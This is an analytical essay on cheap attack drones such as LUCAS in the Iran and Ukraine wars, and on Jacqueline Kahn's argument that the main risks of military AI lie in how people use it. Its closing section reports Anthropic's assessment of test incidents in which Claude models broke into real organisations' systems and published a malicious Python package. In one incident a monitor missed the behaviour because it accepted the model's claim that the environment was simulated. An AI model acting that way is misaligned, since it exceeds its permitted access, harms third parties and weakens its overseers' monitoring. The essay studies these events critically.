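SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, builds the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which is based on the design of captured Shaheds. Horowitz and Kahn say LUCAS went from concept to operational readiness in about 18 months, compared with an average of six years for American weapons. US forces first used it in combat on February 28, 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*).

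On December 3, 2025, US Central Command announced that it had sent a squadron of these drones to the Middle East. The same day, in an article for the Army, Schauer described tests in Arizona with dummy payloads and wrote that the drone's mass-produced warhead did not exist yet. The official in charge spoke of "baby steps" before safety certification. The squadron's drones may well have carried a different warhead, but the deployment was hardly the slow and thorough implementation that Kahn and her co-authors had recommended in 2022.

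Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said during the war that its stock of LUCAS drones was "in the dozens", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut*. "We shipped what we had," he said. Other officials told The Wall Street Journal, according to TechSpot, that LUCAS had hit weapons factories and air-defence sites and contributed to an 83 percent fall in Iranian drone attacks. That contribution was probably small, since there were only dozens of the drones and American and Israeli forces were bombing Iran heavily at the same time.

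The Pentagon then decided to mass-produce the drone, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported in mid-March. The clearest public measure of progress since then is a Pentagon statement of November 4, in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). By that date, the office responsible for unmanned systems had spent about $782 million during the year on equipment for the Middle East and had delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems.

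That sum is almost the same as the $800 million that was supposed to buy 23,000 LUCAS drones in Horowitz and Kahn's example. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the money may have gone on defences, and the statement doesn't give the number of LUCAS drones among the 1,300. Still, it shows how far the calculation was from what the Pentagon could have bought in 2026. Russia's target for its version of the Shahed is up to 1,000 a day.

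Horowitz and Kahn thought the United States could reach similar numbers within months if it changed its policies and invested enough. Published deliveries show little sign of this so far, though they cover only one region and total production may be higher. New producers are still at an early stage. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reported in November that the robotics company Machina had won $9 million to prove it could build the drone with robots at remote locations.

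### Would it work against China?

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, thinks enthusiasm for drones is leading the United States in the wrong direction. In *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), he argues that cheap drones did well in Ukraine because of conditions that would not exist in a Pacific war. Neither side controls the air. Both lost many of their best armoured units early on, and small groups of infantry now hold a front of more than 600 miles. Many Western drones marketed as proven in Ukraine failed there because of jamming and bad weather.

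Bronk's best evidence is that China, which has the world's largest drone industry, is putting its effort into crewed combat aircraft, warships and advanced missiles. He fears that if the United States concentrates too much on drones, it will lose its slim lead in the weapons that would decide a war over the Pacific. But he accepts that the US Army is behind on small drones and on defences against them.

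But China is also studying the drone war. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how its armed forces turn lessons from Ukraine into training, procurement, hardware and force structure. So China's purchases don't show that it considers drones unimportant, and are better evidence that a country can buy both.

Horowitz and Kahn also want to buy both. They call the F-35 fighter, the B-21 bomber and long-range missiles "indispensable", especially in the Pacific, and want cheap weapons to take the easier targets so that the good missiles last longer. Kahn had already described attritable drones as complements in 2023. Buying both answers Bronk's objection in principle, but whether it does so in practice depends on the budget. When Horowitz and Kahn wrote, the United States was spending less than 0.5 percent of its defence budget on fielding precise mass, which could hardly have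 threatened its lead in fighters. A plan to spend $55 billion a year might, so Bronk's warning has become more relevant since he made it.

Range is another problem. DefenseScoop gives LUCAS a range of 500 miles, about half that of a Shahed. It could reach Taiwan from Okinawa or the northern Philippines, where China could attack the launch crews, but it would fall far short if launched from Guam. Horowitz and Kahn recognize this and ask for the longest-range versions.

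*The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Army nevertheless wants to use such drones against warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. Ships are a hard target for a slow drone. At 115 miles an hour, roughly a Shahed's speed, a 500-mile flight takes more than four hours, and a ship doing 25 knots can move 125 miles in that time. Someone would have to track the ship and keep sending the drone new positions through Chinese jamming. Russia's nightly raids on cities are no evidence that this would work. Software might help. The company Shield AI planned a late-2026 demonstration of LUCAS drones coordinating in groups, with one operator controlling any decision to strike.

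The case for mass is strongest if a war with China turns out to be long. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2026) argues that American planners wrongly concluded from their quick victory over Iraq in 1991 that a few advanced weapons mattered more than numbers. Bronk is mostly concerned with which weapons would dominate the fighting, but a country could have the right weapons and still run out of them.

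Lissner and Warden (2026), in *Ukraine and the New Way of War*, also expect that a great-power war could be long and would use up large numbers of missiles and air defences. If the United States ran short of them, it might feel forced to escalate early, perhaps even with nuclear weapons. This risk is another argument for deep stockpiles, and a more serious one than saving money.

They complain that governments have studied the technology and tactics of the Ukraine war more than its strategic lessons, which include the danger of escalation. Washington could put conditions on the missiles it gave Ukraine, but it had less control over Ukraine's own drones, which Kyiv used to strike critical infrastructure inside Russia. If precise mass spreads, more American allies will be able to do the same. That could greatly help Taiwan, but it would also make a war with China harder for Washington to limit.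 Horowitz and Kahn's two March essays focus on production and cost and don't discuss this.

### What still slows adoption

In 2023 Kahn worried about bureaucracy, resistance in the armed services and the difficulty of scaling up production. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) also covers all three, using autonomous drones as its main example. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces and the defence industry. He blames decades of American military superiority for habits that are hard to change without a threat to the country's existence.

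A major war would provide that threat and remove most of the obstacles, but Steckler thinks it might be too late by then. American factories would need substitutes for Chinese drone components, and some of those substitutes don't exist yet. The armed forces would also have to reorganize their units, training and supply to make full use of the drones. Ukraine had to do much of this while at war, but it could still buy Chinese parts. The United States presumably couldn't if it were fighting China.

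This is a problem for Horowitz and Kahn's Liberty ship plan, because a shared design doesn't help much if every factory is waiting for the same motors or magnets. Several of Steckler's recommendations are close to theirs. He wants the Pentagon to invest in small specialized companies, including foreign ones, and to abandon failures quickly. He also insists that it modernize its testing and oversight without gutting them, since soldiers will only use AI systems widely if they trust them.

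## What the war shows about the risks of AI

While Steckler worries that soldiers won't use AI they don't trust, Kahn is more worried that they will trust it too much. She explains this most fully in an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), where she argues that the main dangers of military AI come from its users.

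### Kahn's argument in 2025

Kahn compares AI to electricity, the railroad and the telegraph. AI is a general-purpose technology that helps armed forces by making messy data usable and taking over some of the mental work. None of this requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Kahn calls visions of AGI speculative.

But soldiers may be tempted to stop checking software that relieves them of mental work. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn thinks the primary risks come from the way people use these systems and over-rely on them. She considers it a "myth" that those risks lie in the technology itself or in growing autonomy.

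A "human in the loop", a person who must approve each action, can give "a false sense of security", because that person may approve whatever appears on the screen. In some tasks, human control makes accidents more likely. F/A-18 fighter pilots, for example, keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than an elite pilot can.

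Kahn thinks armed forces can manage the problem better than most organizations because they have so much control over their users. They can test a system before fielding it, train people rigorously and write doctrine on when to rely on it.

Kahn's F/A-18 example suits her argument because crews repeat the launch thousands of times under similar conditions, and everyone can see at once whether it worked. But an officer choosing a target in a tree line may never learn whether the choice was right. The example shows that human control isn't always safer, but it doesn't show that people should give up control of targeting.

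### Patriot and Aegis

A year earlier, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, had compared two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. In automatic mode, they fire at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops them. In semi-automatic mode, they point out threats and a person decides whether to fire. The Army and the Navy trained their crews to use these similar systems in opposite ways.

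The Army's guidance made automatic mode the default, since a ballistic missile leaves crews very little time to think. Training relied on rote drills, and crews also remembered Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, though later investigators found much less evidence of that success than the Army had first claimed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track, so having a human in the loop didn't prevent the error.

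The Navy preferred human decisions. Several sailors took part in identifying each contact, and a training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. However, the edition that Kahn and colleagues quote is from 1991, three years after the Navy's own disaster. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending. They would have done better to trust Aegis, which had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing.

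The two cases are good evidence that a human approval step isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the technology is the lesser problem. Patriot misidentified the aircraft before any operator could trust it too much, and the Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's displays and software as well as the Army's procedures. The same CSET report describes the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people after Boeing added flight-control software and told pilots too little about it. In both cases a machine went wrong and people failed to correct it. Whether the human failure was "primary" depends on which fault would have been easier to fix.

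### What US policy requires

Kahn's doubts about the human in the loop fit existing US policy. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but can then let the weapon select targets on its own. The directive sets out a process for approving autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Kahn likes the "human judgment" wording because commanders stay responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

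Kahn dated the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) to 2013 in her March 2026 NPR interview, but it took effect on November 21, 2012. The current version replaced it in January 2023. The wrong date does not affect her argument.

Some senators want firmer rules. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

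Kahn told NPR that there is "a sliding scale" of where AI belongs, according to the transcript on KENW. She considers logistics and disaster relief easy cases and nuclear decisions off-limits. Targeting software falls between them, and she didn't say where its limits should be. When she denied that AI was deciding who lives and who dies, the host asked how anyone could know. Kahn pointed to the way armed forces integrate the software, but admitted that it was becoming hard to tell "where the AI starts and where the AI stops".

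Her denial is plausible if deciding means authorizing an attack, but software can also shape the choice of targets before that. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in the Iran war through Maven, a data and targeting platform from Palantir, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). In April, a few weeks after the interview, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way for AI to play a larger part in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on documents seen by Bloomberg. Kahn qualified her denial with "not at this moment", and it may soon stop being true.

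### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Pentagon later asked the companies to allow their technology to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to begin operations against Iran.

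Kahn told NPR that the Pentagon and Anthropic had not been far apart, and she blamed their quarrel on "a breakdown of trust" rather than anything the armed forces were then doing with Claude. Her account has good support, since the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon was using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But a California judge had already found a parallel designation, under a different rule, to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was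 ‘illegal and baseless’*).

Kahn's summary left out both surveillance and Anthropic's stated reason for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Better training for soldiers would not answer that objection, because it is about the technology.

### Norms rather than a nuclear-style regime

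A country's domestic policy can't stop its military systems from misinterpreting another country's, or the reverse. For international norms, Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, looked to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative that 49 states had endorsed by January 2024. United Nations talks had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons, which she considered only a fraction of military AI, but the declaration covers uses from targeting to logistics. It asks states to make their systems auditable and limit automation bias.

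Kahn's model is the Cold War's confidence-building measures, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Each addressed a specific way one side might misunderstand the other. She had earlier proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for skirmishes involving autonomous systems in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*. She also wanted nuclear powers to promise separately to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, because the revised declaration had dropped that point. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on that principle in November 2024.

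Since then, the US government has lost interest in the wider project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely sidestepped military norms, according to *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Kahn opposes creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few states can withhold, because even advanced chips get smuggled and efficient software can partly make up for weaker chips. And a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. They would rather work through standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

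The drone war supports their second reason, at least for cheap weapons. Russia and Ukraine both obtained the parts despite sanctions and shortages, and they copied each other's designs. The war is weaker evidence about the largest AI models, which need far more computing power than a drone does. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". If such a system could also escape its makers' control, a standards body that reviews products one sector at a time might act too late.

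### Four risks, and what Ukraine says about them

Kahn's argument best fits the risk of **accidents**. Ukraine's final-guidance software can't call off an attack after the drone loses its radio link, and its recognition models miss targets that pilots can see. Automation bias is more likely at the command post, where an officer may log a target because the software has put a red frame around it. The frequency of such accidents is unknown because neither army publishes figures on friendly fire or civilian deaths caused by AI errors.

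These models also fail differently from Patriot, which follows rules that people wrote. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Its operators may be unable to see why. But people make many such mistakes without AI. Misidentification caused about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012, according to military research cited in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026).

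**Escalation** is harder to study in Ukraine because the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war. Kahn fears that an AI system could malfunction during a tense peace and the other side could mistake this for an attack. The nearest case came in September 2025, when around twenty Russian drones entered Poland and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland consulted its allies, and no wider fighting followed. The incident showed that governments can contain an ambiguous drone incursion, though nothing suggests that AI caused this one. Containment might be harder if software were advising governments, because language models have tended to recommend escalation in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure.

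Ukraine provides more evidence about **spread to hostile groups** than about any other risk. Volunteers built effective weapons from parts they bought online, and guidance software now removes much of the need for a skilled pilot. An armed group that obtains both can attack with less practice than Ukrainian crews needed in 2023. Sullivan writes that AI-enabled weapons are already spreading in Sudan and elsewhere in Africa. Misuse of general-purpose models is a related problem, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes conventional weapons among the seven areas where the company disrupted hostile users.

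Kahn predicted in 2024 that AI would reach non-state groups quickly, but her remedies do little about it. Reducing automation bias won't stop a militia that uses a drone exactly as its designers intended, and militias won't sign a political declaration.

**Loss of control** means that a highly capable AI pursues aims its operators did not intend and they can't stop it. Ukraine's guidance software provides very little evidence about this risk, because it only steers a drone to a marked target and can't make long plans, write code or copy itself to another computer. If it fails, the drone misses or hits the wrong thing, and the failure ends there. Even a million flights, whether they were safe or ended in crashes, would be no evidence of whether an AI able to work alone for days would stay within its instructions.

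The better evidence comes from general-purpose models, which are now entering military use through systems such as Maven. CNAS (2026) expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, which act as well as advise, for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations. Kahn is right that AI can be valuable to armies without AGI, but that doesn't mean the risks can be understood without considering AGI.

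### Is human use the main problem?

Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, disputes the idea that military AI is a "normal" technology, a phrase Kahn also uses. Companies usually adopt AI slowly because mistakes cost them money or bring lawsuits. But armed forces are racing their rivals, and taxpayers, soldiers and civilians bear much of the damage when the technology fails. Secrecy also hides the results. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme attracts foreign arms companies by offering trials at the front without a months-long wait for permits. The Pentagon's AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

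Sullivan's most important example involves no user error. Israeli software reportedly raised the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law requires armies to weigh expected civilian harm one strike at a time, so an army could check every target carefully and still kill far more civilians in total.

Kahn replies in her 2025 essay that armed forces have decades of experience with automation and unusual power over their users, so they could become leaders in using AI responsibly. She also says that bureaucracy slows military AI as it slows other technology. Steckler's account of eight bottlenecks in American adoption supports this, though using it as a reply to Sullivan is an inference. But slow purchasing isn't the same as careful testing. And in her best example, Patriot, the Army had taught crews, through its doctrine and training, to trust the machine too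 much. Her solution depends on armed forces correcting habits that they have strong reasons to keep.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a more technical criticism in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They point out that Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets. They accept that automation bias is a danger, but they also list possible faults in the model itself. An enemy might corrupt its training data, or the model might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over important ones. It might also underestimate civilian casualties because its users prefer low numbers. Even a well-trained officer could miss this if every figure on the screen came from the same system.

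Kahn had already argued in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons were too narrow, so she agrees with much of the memo. That year she also named poisoned data and "alignment difficulties" among the reasons AI can work in tests and fail in war. She recommends testing systems thoroughly before fielding them. Judging from her essay, she would probably object to the memo's proposal that a person carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. One reviewer with 100 targets in a 12-hour shift would have about seven minutes for each, and might soon approve them by habit. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 also warned that AI targeting might outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

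That objection is fair, but it makes the quality of the model more important, because if people can't catch most errors, designers have to prevent them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Kahn's three-part framework includes design, but her design cases are mostly about cockpit displays and controls, and they don't deal with a model that has learned the wrong goal.

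The most direct evidence about these risks comes from outside the war. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

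In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that judgement after rerunning parts of the record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

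Kahn's essay predates the assessment, but she could reply that people made the first mistake, gave the model false information and ran it without the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, which fits Kahn's recommendation of better testing practice.

This strong reply explains only part of what happened. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models misbehaved in about 30 percent of comparable tests. The human error was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the models. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated.

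All the models in the assessment kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did, so the assessment does not show an AI escaping human control to pursue its own plans. However, Anthropic was judging its own products, and an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR is still to come. An agent that pursues an assigned task too recklessly could still do an army serious harm. Kahn's claim that the main risk lies in how people use AI is reasonable for a drone that follows a truck, but the model's own behaviour matters at least as much for an agent that can work alone for 34 hours, as some of these did.
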